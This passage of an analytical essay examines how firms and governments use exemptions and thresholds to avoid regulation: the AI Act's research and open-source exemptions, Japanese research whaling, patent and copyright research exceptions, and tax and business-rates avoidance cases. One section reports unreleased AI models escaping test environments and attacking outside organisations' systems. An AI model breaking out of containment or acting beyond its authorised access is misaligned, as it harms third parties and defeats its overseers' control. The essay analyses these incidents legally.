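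The AI Act partly follows this approach. The Commission can designate a model below 10^25 if its capabilities or impact match those of models above the threshold, based on factors such as benchmark results and the number of users. A developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that it doesn't belong in the stricter category. Stopping at 9.9 × 10^24 therefore doesn't guarantee lighter treatment, although most developers can still tell from the threshold which rules apply to them.

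This defence is weaker in California, where SB 53 gives no agency the power to designate a smaller model. The state's technology department can only recommend new definitions to the legislature each year. Even in Europe, the Commission has to know about a smaller model before it can designate it, and only developers above the threshold have to notify the Commission. Officials would have to learn of a highly capable small model from its public performance, other regulators or the scientific panel that advises them.

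## Claiming a research, non-profit or open-source exemption

Anyone with Nvidia's specifications can check whether a chip falls below an export limit. Other exemptions depend on the purpose of an activity or the kind of organisation doing it. For instance, the international whaling treaty lets governments permit whaling for scientific research, and European copyright law gives research bodies copying rights that companies lack.

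To claim a purpose, someone only has to write it down, but disproving it is expensive because most of the evidence is in the claimant's own files and people often have several purposes at once. A legal status such as "non-profit" is easier to check, but it is weak evidence of who will use the organisation's work. In the earlier arithmetic, s is close to zero, and q depends mainly on whether an opponent is willing to pay for a long case.

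### Whales killed for research

In 1982 the International Whaling Commission (IWC), which administers a 1946 treaty, voted to set the limits for commercial whaling at zero. Japan objected, but withdrew its objection in 1986. The following season it began a research programme in the Antarctic, called JARPA, under Article VIII of the treaty, which lets a government permit its nationals to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research", in whatever numbers it thinks fit. The IWC's scientific committee comments on the plans but can't veto them. The treaty also allows the sale of the meat.

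Japan killed more than 6,700 minke whales in 18 years under JARPA. Its successor, JARPA II, began in November 2005, before the committee had finished reviewing the first programme, and had no end date. Japan said it would monitor the Antarctic ecosystem, model competition between whale species, track changes in whale stocks and improve the management of minke whales. Japan also doubled the target for minke whales and added two other species.

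Australia sued in the International Court of Justice in May 2010. *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014), the court's summary of its judgment, compares the yearly targets with the catches.

| Species | Yearly target | Whales killed |
|---|---|---|
| Minke | 850, give or take 10% | 853 in 2005–06, about 450 in several later seasons, 170 in 2010–11, 103 in 2012–13 |
| Fin | 50 | 18 in the first seven seasons together |
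| Humpback | 50 | None |

The judges declined to define scientific research, and rejected a four-part definition from one of Australia's experts because it described only good research. They treated "for purposes of" as a separate requirement, under which a programme's design and implementation had to be reasonable in relation to its stated objectives.

The court's test did not consider officials' motives. Australia had quoted the head of Japan's Fisheries Agency, who told a parliamentary committee in 2012 that the programme was needed for a steady supply of minke meat. Under the test, wanting meat or selling it to fund the work couldn't disqualify a programme whose research justified the killing. Nor could either reason justify killing more whales than the research needed.

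JARPA II counted as scientific research in a broad sense, but it failed the second requirement. The judges accepted that researchers could get some of the data only from dead whales, but found no evidence that Japan had studied whether other methods could replace some of the killing. JARPA II had much the same aims as the earlier programme, JARPA, which made it hard to see why it needed twice as many minke whales. By Japan's own calculations, the fin and humpback targets were too small to produce the information it wanted.

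The catches cast further doubt on the targets. Japan fell short of them year after year without revising the targets or the aims, and said it could still get meaningful results from far fewer whales. If so, it had no evident need for a target of 850. After killing about 3,600 minke whales, Japan could point to only two peer-reviewed papers, neither of which concerned the programme's stated objectives.

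On March 31, 2014, the court ruled by twelve votes to four that the permits fell outside Article VIII. It ordered Japan to revoke them and to issue no more under JARPA II. Ingraham had treated the lack of forks in the Seventh Avenue hotel's dining room as evidence that nobody had come to eat, and the court similarly treated a sample size that nobody adjusted to the results as evidence that the programme was not for research.

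### Bad science or disguised whaling

The four dissenting judges, Owada, Abraham, Bennouna and Yusuf, each wrote an opinion. Abraham objected that a phrase like "for purposes of" refers to aims, so a court can't apply it without asking what the state was trying to do. The majority had examined sample sizes instead, and he thought it was acting as a scientific committee and had ended up with doubts rather than proof. Owada would have presumed good faith and required Australia to prove otherwise. He added that flaws in a research programme don't turn it into commercial whaling.

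Bennouna argued that the court had to show JARPA II was commercial, because Australia relied on bans on commercial whaling. He didn't think Japan ran the programme for profit. Yusuf pointed out that the IWC's scientific committee had found some of the data useful. He thought the judgment amounted to a finding of bad faith that the majority was unwilling to state.

The dissenters were right that the test can't distinguish a sincere but poorly planned study from a pretext. But a rule requiring proof of bad faith would have left the exemption open to almost anyone, since governments rarely record that their research is a cover. Judge Keith, who voted with the majority, required only that Japan's decisions be supported by coherent scientific reasoning, not that they be correct. He found that the planners had given the central questions little or no thought.

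Another weakness of the test is that the claimant writes the objectives. A government that loses can return with better documentation and new objectives that fit the number of whales it wants to kill.

### What Japan did next

Japan called off its next Antarctic hunt and then announced new research whaling, according to the South China Morning Post's *Japan to start new ‘research whaling’ in Antarctic, despite IWC resolution*. Japan's Fisheries Agency, in *The Judgment of the International Court of Justice*, stressed that the court had not rejected lethal methods as such. The new programme, NEWREP-A, began in the 2015–16 season and was planned to run for twelve years. The Institute of Cetacean Research maintains that the programme's design followed the court's guidance, and says its main aim was to prepare for sustainable commercial whaling of Antarctic minke whales.

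Legal Planet's *Japan Removes Whaling from ICJ Jurisdiction* (2015) reports that an expert review concluded Japan's proposal did not demonstrate a need to kill whales. Japan went ahead, taking 333 minke whales a year, which was well under half the old target but more than three times the 2012–13 catch.

Japan also made it much harder to bring a second lawsuit against it in the same court. In a declaration of October 6, the Government of Japan (2015) excluded disputes about research on "living resources of the sea" from those it would let the ICJ decide, and left them to the procedures of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. The declaration lowered q, the chance of rejection, without changing the research.

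Japan eventually gave up the exemption. It left the whaling treaty in mid-2019 and resumed commercial whaling, with a first-season limit of 383 whales, according to *Understanding Japan’s Resumption of Commercial Whaling under International Law* (2023). The fleet now hunts only in Japan's own waters. The Antarctic hunt ended five years after the judgment, when Japan no longer needed to call its whaling research.

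### A university's legitimate business

American patent law has a judge-made exemption for experimental use. In *Madey v. Duke University* (2002), the Federal Circuit interpreted it so narrowly that an ordinary university laboratory could hardly use it.

The physicist John Madey moved his laser laboratory from Stanford to Duke in 1989. He personally owned two patents that covered some of the equipment. Duke removed him as director in 1997 and kept using the equipment after he resigned the next year. When Madey sued, the trial judge accepted Duke's experimental-use defence, relying on a policy document that described the university as dedicated to teaching and research. The judge also expected Madey to prove that the use was not experimental.

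The appeals court reversed the trial judge on both points. Duke had to prove that the exemption applied, and the exemption covered only work done "for amusement, to satisfy idle curiosity, or for strictly philosophical inquiry". The judges reasoned that even research with no commercial application advances a university's legitimate business, because it educates students and attracts grants. Duke's non-profit status did not decide whether it qualified. In the law-journal article *Madey v. Duke University*, Cai concludes that the ruling practically eliminated the defence for academic research.

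The ICJ compared the whaling programme with its own aims, so a well-designed programme could have passed. Duke could not have qualified by improving its experiments, because the American judges looked at the institution's business. Their test is very hard to game, since a drug company can't qualify by calling a product trial an experiment, but it also rejects most genuine researchers (the risk labelled r in the earlier arithmetic). That is acceptable if the exemption exists for hobbyists, but it is a serious defect if the exemption exists for science.

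### Research under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act contains two research exemptions. Under Article 2(6), the Act doesn't apply to an AI system or model if scientific research and development was the "sole purpose" for which someone built it and brought it into use. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on any system or model before it goes on the market or into service, but not testing in real-world conditions.

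The AI Act's "sole purpose" requirement in Article 2(6) is stricter than the whaling treaty, which allowed a research programme to supply meat as well. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) argues that the exception is narrow and that a developer can't rely on it merely because it uses a model in-house. Under the Act's preamble, reproduced in the AI Act Explorer, systems not developed solely for research remain covered even when researchers use them.

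The Act doesn't define "scientific research and development", and Yew and colleagues note that it doesn't clearly exclude commercial work. A company that uses an unreleased model to help design its next one could argue that this is solely research. The claim would mostly just delay the Act's application, because a product of exempt research falls under the Act once the company launches it.

The EU AI Act has separate exemptions for open-source developers. It doesn't apply to AI systems released under free and open-source licences unless they are high-risk, involve a prohibited practice or carry special transparency duties. General-purpose models get only a partial exemption. Their developers don't have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model if they publish its parameters, its architecture and information on its use, under a licence that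 lets others use, modify and distribute it. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data. Models that pose systemic risk don't qualify for the partial exemption.

### Three tiers of predicted avoision

Yew and colleagues cite estimates that compliance can cost up to €400,000 for some systems and may add up to 17% to development costs. Fines for the worst violations reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide revenue. Firms therefore have reason to avoid the duties while staying within the Act's wording. Yew and colleagues sort the ways of doing this into three tiers, according to how much of the Act still applies to a firm that succeeds.

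| Tier | What the firm attempts | A predicted example |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | To stay outside the Act altogether | Run the AI abroad and send only the output of ordinary software into the EU |
| Exemptions | To qualify for a full or partial exclusion | Organise commercial work as research |
| Categories | To land in a class with lighter duties | Sell a teaching system as a general-purpose model that schools can use |

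The first tier also includes adding human review so that a system no longer looks autonomous, and the third includes staying below the compute threshold. The taxonomy includes only manoeuvres that meet the same three tests for avoision as hiring a jockey in Jakarta.

A manoeuvre can pass all three even if no one has tried it. Most of the AI examples are predictions supported by precedents such as Japan's whaling, and Yew and colleagues acknowledge that some may prove implausible once courts interpret the Act. The taxonomy is therefore more useful for deciding where to look for these manoeuvres than for estimating how often firms use them.

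Some entries also depend on a debatable view of the Act's purpose. Yew and colleagues suggest that a firm undermines the research exemption if it keeps its findings secret, hoards talented researchers or patents its results to keep rivals out. They infer this partly from the EU's general support for open science and a level playing field. But the exemption does not require publication, and the preamble says the Act should support innovation and respect the freedom of science. A company that does real research and keeps the results secret may be genuinely complying.

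The example of research "leaking" into products is stronger. A firm could assemble a dataset in an exempt research project, knowing that a product team will probably use it later. The Act would cover the finished product, but nobody would have applied the Act's safeguards during data collection.

### Open-washing

Yew and colleagues call it open-washing when a developer describes a model as open source but gives outsiders little they can use. The developer might withhold parts of the technology or its documentation, make people apply for access, or attach a restrictive licence. The Act exempts open-source models because legislators expected them to help other European researchers and companies, which a model can't do if nobody else can use it.

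The Act left "free and open-source licence" undefined, and the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines supplied much of the definition. Under the guidelines, a licence doesn't qualify if it limits users to research or non-commercial work, forbids redistribution, or requires a separate licence for some commercial uses or for businesses above a certain size. A qualifying licence may require credit to the developer and distribution on similar terms, and may include proportionate restrictions on uses that pose a serious risk to safety or fundamental rights. The developer can't charge for the model, either directly or by making people buy a service that they need in order to use it.

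Meta's licence for its Llama 3 models is an example of what the definition excludes. Meta let most people use the models free of charge and described them as open source, but a company with more than 700 million monthly users had to ask for a separate licence. That clause affected very few companies, but it still disqualifies the licence under the guidelines. A regulator can apply this test by reading a few pages. Like other tests that are easy to apply, it excludes some models that serve much of the exemption's purpose.

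The exemption can also cover models that do little to serve its purpose. The guidelines don't require developers to release their training data, and Yew and colleagues raise the possibility that a model with a fully open licence may be too expensive for most people to run. But a high running cost is weak evidence that a developer is gaming the exemption. DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 under a very permissive licence. At one byte per parameter, the model's 671 billion parameters take up 671 gigabytes, more than the 640 gigabytes of memory on a server's eight H100 chips. Few users could run the full model at home, but other companies soon hosted it and sold access, and DeepSeek also published smaller versions.

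The guidelines are the Commission's own reading and don't bind the courts, so a developer could still argue for a looser definition.

### Tests that reached other people's computers

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that unreleased models had broken out of an isolated test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. Anthropic then reported that its Claude model had entered three organisations' systems during security tests. According to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*, a testing partner had misconfigured the environment and given the model real internet access.

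Nothing suggests that either company ran these tests to obtain an exemption, so they aren't substitutes in the sense used here. But it is unclear how far an exemption for testing extends when the test affects outsiders. The exclusion for real-world testing doesn't fit an escape well, because an escape is unplanned and *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* describes such testing as a temporary trial outside the laboratory, with human participants and official approval, to gather data.

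A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* gave a different answer. The official said the Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but the Act takes effect if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. The Commission also told MLex (2026) that internal use of a model might itself count as placing it on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this was "not enough for legal certainty". He thinks the Act needs updating if the exemption is broad enough to cover the escapes.

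The official's reading makes the exemption depend on how the test turns out. Two developers could run the same test behind equally weak barriers, and the Act would apply only to the one whose model got out. Developers would have a reason to build better barriers, but regulators could do nothing until a model had got out.

Another route is Article 55, which requires developers of systemic-risk models to assess and reduce risks, including those that arise during development. That duty would make little sense if everything before release were exempt. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg (*Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*) that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This reading would cover both developers in the example. But Article 2(8) exempts testing on models as well as systems, and OpenAI's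 models were unreleased, so the company can argue that the duty didn't yet apply to them.

By early December the Commission was studying the companies' replies to its questions. Bloomberg's sources expected formal proceedings that month or in January.

### Copying for science

Training an image generator requires millions of pictures, most of them under copyright. The EU's 2019 copyright directive has two exceptions for text and data mining, which is the copying of works so that software can analyse them. Article 4 lets anyone mine lawfully accessible works unless the owner has opted out, and for online works the opt-out must be machine-readable. Article 3 lets research organisations mine works for scientific research, and the owner can't opt out.

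To qualify, an organisation must have research as its primary goal and either be non-profit, reinvest all its profits in research, or have a public-interest mission that the state recognises. It doesn't qualify if a company with decisive influence over it gets preferential access to the results.

Critics say companies can get around the opt-out through what they call data laundering, in which a university or non-profit gathers the material under research rules and a company then uses the result in a product. The writer Andy Baio described several cases in 2022. Meta had trained a video generator partly on some ten million clips that Oxford researchers had collected from the stock-footage company Shutterstock. Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, had helped pay for the datasets of LAION, a small non-profit in Hamburg.

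LAION's largest dataset lists nearly six billion images, each as a web link with a text description. To build it, the association downloaded images and used software to check that the descriptions matched. One image, by the photographer Robert Kneschke, came from the website of a picture agency whose terms prohibited automated downloading. Kneschke sued LAION for making the copy.

The Hamburg Regional Court ruled against Kneschke in September 2024. It held that building a dataset can count as scientific research even if the dataset yields no discoveries by itself, because researchers can use it to make discoveries later. It found LAION's purpose non-commercial because LAION gave the dataset away, even though companies also used it. Some of LAION's members worked for AI companies, and Stability AI had provided support, but Kneschke hadn't shown that any company controlled LAION and got its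 results ahead of others.

The agency's terms couldn't stop LAION because it qualified under the research exception. The judges still remarked that a reservation in ordinary English might be machine-readable, given how well software can now interpret language.

Hamburg's higher regional court dismissed Kneschke's appeal in December 2025. It agreed that the research exception applied, and held that LAION could also rely on the general exception. On the evidence before it, when LAION made the copy in 2021, software couldn't reliably recognise a reservation written in prose. The court allowed a further appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

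The burden of proof mattered here, as it did in *Madey*. A photographer can see that a company has funded a non-profit but can't easily find out what the two agreed about access.

The directive's preamble suggests that legislators did not want to keep research and business apart, which also weakens the charge of laundering. It says that EU policy encourages universities to work with companies, and it extends the exception to research done in public-private partnerships. If the aim was to produce knowledge that European industry could use, a free dataset that companies use serves that aim.

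The exception also covers less than the word "laundering" implies. LAION published links, so a company that wants the pictures has to download them itself, and in the EU it needs its own legal basis for doing so, usually Article 4, under which opt-outs apply. A company gains more if the research organisation hands over a trained model, because the company then doesn't have to copy the pictures.

The directive only partly covers such arrangements. It disqualifies an organisation when the same company has both decisive influence over it and preferential access. A company that pays for one project at a large university but does not control the university could negotiate early access to the model, and the university would keep its exemption.

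## How courts decide whether a substitute counts

Hiscock asked why a Sunday customer had come to the hotel, and the judges in the whaling case compared a research programme with its stated aims. In each case, they were interpreting a single provision. Tax judges see so many substitutes that they have developed tests they can apply to almost any rule. These tests are easiest to compare when applied to the same facts.

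In England the owner of an empty commercial building has to pay business rates, a local property tax, once it has stood empty for three months (six for industrial buildings). If someone then occupies it for long enough, the owner gets a new exemption when it next falls empty. Until April 2024 six weeks was enough. A company called Principled Offsite Logistics, or POLL, took short leases of empty offices, stored boxes of worthless material in them for six weeks, then removed the boxes. The owner covered the rates for those six weeks and paid nothing for the next three months, so over a cycle of about 19 weeks the owner paid 32% of the normal bill.

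According to the Court of Appeal in *City of London v 48th Street Holdings* (2026), POLL claimed to have saved its clients more than £500 million. Both sides agreed that the boxes' only purpose was to reduce rates. POLL promised to refund its share of the savings if the scheme failed, so owners risked little. An older version used boxes of business records that the occupier was legally required to keep, and some tests treat those boxes differently from ones that serve only to reduce rates.

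### A company that lasted six days

The American tests go back to September 1928. Evelyn Gregory owned all of United Mortgage Corporation, which held 1,000 shares in another company, Monitor Securities. She wanted to sell the Monitor shares and keep the money. If United Mortgage had simply handed her the shares, she would have received a taxable dividend. But shareholders could receive stock tax-free in a corporate reorganisation, so she arranged one. The US Supreme Court's *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935) sets out the steps:

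1. On September 18 Gregory created a new company, Averill Corporation.
2. Three days later United Mortgage transferred the Monitor shares to Averill, which issued all its own shares to Gregory.
3. On September 24 she dissolved Averill, which had done no other business, and received the Monitor shares.
4. She immediately sold them for $133,333.33.

Gregory subtracted a cost of $57,325.45 from the $133,333.33 she received and reported a capital gain of $76,007.88. At the 12.5% rate then charged on such gains, she owed about $9,500. The tax commissioner said the full $133,333.33 was a dividend, which was subject to a surtax that rose to 20%.

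The statute defined a reorganisation to include a transfer of assets from one company to another, if the first company or its shareholders controlled the second immediately afterwards. Gregory's transfer met every term of this definition, and the Board of Tax Appeals ruled for her. It reasoned that Congress had drafted the definition so carefully that judges should apply it literally.

Judge Learned Hand reversed that decision for the Second Circuit in *Helvering v. Gregory* (1934). He rejected the commissioner's view that the steps were nullities, because Averill had existed and had owned the shares. But he thought Congress had used "reorganisation" to mean a change made in the course of running a business, and Averill had no business. The Supreme Court agreed unanimously. Justice Sutherland accepted that people may lawfully reduce their taxes, and said Gregory's motive didn't settle the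 matter. He asked whether what she had done, apart from the tax motive, was what the statute was meant to cover.

Some lawyers read this narrowly, as the judges' explanation of what one word meant. Others read it broadly, as adding a condition to the whole tax code that no transaction earns a tax benefit unless it has some other purpose. The worthless boxes would fail under either reading. The records would fare better under the narrow one, because storing things a business needs is an ordinary way to occupy a warehouse.

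### Two conditions in the tax code

American courts developed the broad reading into the economic substance doctrine, which Congress wrote into section 7701(o) of the tax code in 2010. A transaction now has economic substance only if it meets two conditions:

- It meaningfully changes the taxpayer's economic position, apart from federal income tax.
- The taxpayer has a substantial purpose for it, apart from federal income tax.

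Some courts had previously accepted either condition alone. If business rates worked the same way, the worthless boxes would fail both conditions, and the records probably would too. Someone did need to keep the records, but storage worth a few hundred pounds would hardly be a substantial reason for an arrangement that saved more than £100,000.

If courts applied the two conditions to every transaction, they would also cancel benefits that Congress meant people to have. For example, a company has no purpose apart from tax when it builds a solar plant that would lose money without a tax credit. Section 7701(o) therefore covers only transactions to which the doctrine is "relevant", and requires courts to decide relevance as if the section had never been enacted. Federal Tax Procedure's *Liberty Global's Tax Scam Fails in Tenth Circuit* (2026), a blog post that strongly favours the government,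 says the judges in the leading recent case disagreed mainly over the word "relevant".

The case came from the 2017 tax reform, which introduced a deduction for certain foreign dividends and a new tax on some foreign income. The two took effect at slightly different times, according to Davis Polk's *Divided 10th Circuit affirms District Court economic substance doctrine*. The telecoms company Liberty Global restructured a foreign subsidiary and sold it before the end of the tax year to use the gap. The plan, known as Project Soy, produced a $2.4 billion deduction, and the company sued for a tax refund of about $110 million.

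In April 2026 the Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court in Denver, rejected the claim by two votes to one. Proskauer's *In Liberty Global, the Tenth Circuit Leaves Taxpayers with an Opinion* quotes the majority as holding that the economic substance doctrine is relevant at least when a taxpayer tries to "mechanically utilize" the tax code for a benefit Congress didn't intend. Steptoe's *Tenth Circuit endorses broad application of economic substance doctrine* explains that the majority considered the plan as a whole, even though some of its steps were ordinary business transactions that courts would normally leave alone.

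Judge Eid dissented, and did so again in August when the full court refused to rehear the case. Two of the court's twelve judges joined her. In her opinion, printed with the order in the Tenth Circuit's *Liberty Global v. United States* (2026), she argued that relevance must be a real threshold and that judges should decide it by looking at how earlier courts had used the doctrine. The US Tax Court had taken that view in *Patel v. Commissioner* (2025).

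Under the majority's version, the threshold adds little. A judge who has already found that Congress didn't intend the benefit has nearly decided the case, and the two conditions only confirm the result. Eid's version makes outcomes easier to predict, but it gives tax planners an advantage with new provisions, because no earlier court could have applied the doctrine to a deduction that Congress created in 2017.

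### Asking what the words cover

English judges reached similar results without a separate doctrine. In *W T Ramsay Ltd v Inland Revenue Commissioners* (1981), a farming company with a large taxable gain had bought a ready-made scheme to create a loss. It made two loans on linked terms, so that one rose in value by as much as the other fell. It then claimed the loss and argued that the matching gain was exempt. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, considered the steps together and found that the scheme had produced neither a gain nor a loss.

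For two decades lawyers argued over whether *Ramsay* had created a special rule against tax avoidance. The House of Lords ended the argument in *Barclays Mercantile v Mawson* (2004). A Barclays company had bought a gas pipeline from an Irish utility for about £91 million and leased it back. The utility had to leave the money on deposit as security, so most of it went round in a circle. Barclays claimed the tax allowance for buying equipment to lease out. The judges allowed the claim because Barclays had really bought a pipeline and leased it, and the allowance depended on what the buyer spent and acquired, not on what the seller did with the money.

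Judges now first read the provision in light of its purpose to find out what kind of facts it covers, then consider whether the actual facts, viewed realistically and as a whole, are of that kind. A transaction with no purpose except avoiding tax often fails at the second step, but only because Parliament rarely means to exempt such transactions. The American appeals court took a similar approach when it asked what "designed" meant for Ford's vans.

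Under this approach, the result depends heavily on the provision's wording. A transaction that exists only for tax reasons may satisfy a provision about spending money, as the pipeline lease did, but two loans that cancel out don't satisfy a provision about a loss. To apply this approach to the boxes, a judge has to know what Parliament meant by "occupied".

### The European test for abuse

The EU's Court of Justice developed a test that explicitly includes intention. In *Emsland-Stärke* (2000), a German company exported potato starch products to Switzerland and collected a European export subsidy. The goods cleared Swiss customs and went straight back to Germany, unaltered and on the same transport. The company paid import duty on their return, so the trip made sense only if the subsidy exceeded the duty.

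The exporter had met the written conditions, but the judges held that it would still lose the subsidy if a national court found two elements. The objective element is that meeting the conditions did not achieve the purpose of the rules. The subjective element is an intention to gain an advantage by creating those conditions artificially. Evidence that the exporter had colluded with the Swiss buyer could help prove that intention.

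*Halifax* (2006) extended the test to value added tax. Banks can reclaim very little of the VAT on their costs, and Halifax could reclaim less than 5%. When it wanted to build some call centres, it routed the building contracts through subsidiaries that expected to reclaim all the VAT. The judges held that a scheme is abusive if the tax advantage would be contrary to the purpose of the rules and objective factors show that gaining it was the essential aim. The ban on abuse doesn't apply where the activity may have some explanation other than the tax advantage. When a court finds abuse, it taxes the parties as if they had never taken the abusive steps.

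The test is easy to apply to English business rates, although EU law never governed them. The worthless boxes meet both elements, since the office stayed unused and nobody had any other reason to put them there. The records are a harder case. Almost all of the warehouse stayed empty, which defeats the rule's purpose, but the occupier can explain its use of the space as document storage. A judge would have to decide whether that explanation was genuine or contrived.

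### Sixteen pallets in a warehouse

The wholesaler Makro had an empty warehouse of 140,000 square feet in Coventry. Tonkin (2012), in *Rateable occupation must be beneficial to occupier*, reports that the company stored 16 pallets of its own documents there from November 25, 2009, to January 12, 2010. They took up 0.2% of the floor, or about 280 square feet. Estates Gazette's *Empty rates avoidance ruled OK* puts the saving in empty rates over the following six months at just over £117,000.

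A district judge rejected the scheme, relying on the *Ramsay* cases, but Judge Jarman reversed that ruling in the High Court in 2012. Liability for an occupied building falls on whoever occupies "all or part" of it, so occupying a small part is enough. Judges had also long required occupation to be of some value to the occupier. Storing documents that Makro was legally required to keep had some value, even though Makro could have stored them elsewhere. Briggs (2012), in *No trifling matter*, objected that the decision went against the aims of reforms made only four years earlier.

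### One transmitter, two results

In 2013 the High Court considered two schemes that used small radio transmitters. In one, a marketing company leased an empty warehouse for 43 days and installed a Bluetooth transmitter. The judge held that the company occupied the building, even though the device took up a tiny fraction of the space.

In the other case, a charity leased empty premises and fitted transmitters that offered free Wi-Fi and sent crime-prevention messages by Bluetooth, according to Shirt's *Empty property business rates scheme challenged in High Court*. It then claimed the 80% reduction in business rates for charities. *Charitable relief from business rates*, by 33 Bedford Row, explains that the relief applies only if a charity uses a building "wholly or mainly" for charitable purposes. The charity lost in the High Court in *Public Safety Charitable Trust v Milton Keynes Council*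 (2013). According to a summary by the barristers' chambers 11KBW, Mr Justice Sales required extensive charitable use, not merely some.

Neither result depended on the tenant's sincerity. The messages may have done some good, and a charity that filled a building with blood-pressure clinics to save its landlord money would have passed the charity rule. Although a transmitter can occupy part of a warehouse, it can't put most of the building to use. Makro's pallets would presumably have failed the rule too, even if a charity had owned them.

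### Leases to companies with nothing

Other landlords tried to change who owed the tax. The "owner" of an empty building has to pay rates on it, and the 1988 Act defines the owner as the person "entitled to possession". The UK Supreme Court's *Hurstwood Properties (A) Ltd and others v Rossendale Borough Council and another* (2021) concerned landlords who leased empty buildings to shell companies that had no assets or business. In one version of the scheme, the landlord put the shell into voluntary liquidation, because companies in liquidation don't pay rates on empty property, and then prolonged the liquidation. In the other, the shell ran up a rates bill and then dissolved. Its lease passed to the Crown, along with the liability, and the council might not find out for a long time.

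The leases were legally genuine, so under ordinary property law each shell had the right to possess its building. The UK Supreme Court nevertheless held unanimously that the shells weren't "entitled to possession" for the purpose of the tax. Parliament had taxed empty buildings to push owners into using them, so it had aimed the tax at whoever actually had the power to decide to use them, and the landlords had kept that power. The court rejected the councils' other argument, that judges should disregard the shells' status as separate companies, and relied only on the meaning of the statute.

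The judges could do this because "entitled to possession" can mean entitled on paper or entitled in practice. They would have had much more trouble if the Act had used a clearer proxy and taxed "the person named in the lease", and the shells might well have counted.

Landlords then argued that the ruling covered only shells abusing insolvency law. Lord Justice Holgate rejected this in the Court of Appeal case *R (Emeraldshaw Limited) v Sheffield Magistrates' Court* (2025). He held more generally that the person with the legal right to possession is the owner, unless that person has no practical ability to use the right and received it only to avoid rates. The landlord in that case had leased its building to a charity for a nominal rent, put a steel fence round the site and demolished part of it, but maintained that the charity could still have held events there. Holgate also refused to treat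 the features of the Supreme Court case as a checklist, because landlords' advisers could then have designed a scheme that lacked one item.

A scheme in Keighley failed for similar reasons. It relied on the exemption for places of worship, using a former bank and two companies called Room for Faith and Local Faith. Solicitors Journal's *A&P68 Limited v City of Bradford* reports that the companies never obtained the certificate they needed, and that nothing suggested anyone had worshipped in the building. In 2026 the High Court held that the building's original owner still owed £14,348.90.

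### Boxes of nothing

Like the items in Makro's warehouse, POLL's boxes were physically there, but like the shells, they had no purpose apart from the tax. In 2018 Mr Justice Kerr accepted the scheme. Since 1949 judges have required occupation to be actual, exclusive, of some benefit to the occupier and not too brief. Kerr thought the occupancy itself could be the benefit. POLL's business was to "plant the occupier's flag", and he saw nothing in the ordinary meaning of the word that required a further purpose.

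The Court of Appeal overruled that decision in July 2026. Lady Justice Falk, writing for all three judges, found the reasoning circular. The boxes amounted to occupation only if they benefited someone, they benefited someone only if they earned a new exemption, and they earned the exemption only if they amounted to occupation. Every earlier case had involved some use, however eccentric, that existed independently of the tax. She added that POLL's reading would make two-thirds of the tax optional, since owners could move rubbish in and out themselves.

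POLL complained that this judged people by their motives, which are irrelevant to occupation under English law. Falk replied that POLL had itself brought motive in, because the only benefit it could point to was the one it hoped for. That answers the argument about benefit, but her conclusion is limited to cases where creating occupation is the "sole aim", so motive still matters to some extent.

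The City of London didn't challenge schemes that use real records, and the judges left those undecided. Addleshaw Goddard's *Mitigating business rates liability on empty properties* (2026) asks whether it would be enough if somebody paid £1 to store the boxes. It probably wouldn't, since Falk said English courts can ignore a commercially irrelevant condition added to a scheme to secure a tax advantage, though she left open how far that principle applies to business rates. POLL's side of the case may not be over, because by August there was an application to take it to the Supreme Court. The government also wrote to councils urging them to review box schemes, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Ministry urges councils to review 'box-shifting' schemes* (2026).

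### Snails

Farm buildings are exempt from business rates, and some owners of empty offices have brought in snails to claim the exemption. Grahams' *Snail farms discovered in London offices in tax avoidance scheme* (2025) reports that Westminster council's officers found crates of them in central London. Property Surveying's *Snail farm in Liverpool claims exemption from business rates*, about an office block there, gives a price of £14 for a kilogram, or about 200 snails. Established producers told the council that a viable farm would need thousands, with a lot of feeding and cleaning. Liverpool said it had not granted any such exemption.

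The best-known court case involving snails was about whether leases were shams, not whether a substitute counted. A sham is a document that the parties never meant to act on. An owner in Leeds had let offices for 21 weeks at a nominal rent, under leases that allowed the tenant to use some of them only for snail farming. The law firm Charles Russell Speechlys points out that nobody could have farmed snails there, so the tenant could do no legitimate business. In 2021, the High Court upheld an order for £105,728.70 in the dispute, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Judge rejects appeal in 'snails in crates' business rates dispute*.

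That case doesn't settle what happens when both the snails and the lease are genuine. After the box ruling, a council would have a strong argument that keeping a few crates of snails with no intention of selling them isn't farming. A landlord who sold some snails would be in a better position, similar to Makro's with its documents.

### The case for stopping at the words

A textualist, who thinks judges should apply what a statute says and leave its aims to the legislature, would object to much of this. Textualists argue that people must be able to find out what the law is before they act, that only the legislature may change it, and that a statute is often a compromise, so its wording may be all that the people who voted for it agreed on. If all three are true, someone who meets the written conditions is entitled to the benefit, whatever her reasons.

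The classic English authority is *Inland Revenue Commissioners v Duke of Westminster* (1936). The Duke signed deeds promising annual payments to his gardener and other staff. He could deduct these payments from his income, but not wages, and he told the staff he expected them to take only the balance of their pay as wages. The House of Lords allowed the deduction by four votes to one. Lord Tomlin said that everyone is entitled to arrange his affairs to pay less tax if he can.

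The leading modern American example is *Summa Holdings v. Commissioner* (2017). To subsidize exporters, Congress had created a type of company that exists only on paper and pays no corporate income tax. A family arranged for two sons' tax-free retirement accounts to own one of these companies, and the family business paid it commissions. Each son had contributed $3,500 to his account, which held more than $3 million by 2008. The tax authority said the payments were in substance a dividend to the shareholders, followed by contributions to the accounts far above the legal limit. The Sixth Circuit ruled for the family. Congress had designed this type of company to have no substance, so Judge Sutton saw little sense in looking for it.

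#### Fair notice

Sutton compared the tax authority to Caligula, who posted Rome's tax laws in tiny writing where nobody could read them. *"Form" Determines "Substance"* (2022), a law-journal article, builds on the comparison and argues that judges who apply an unannounced purpose make law retroactively.

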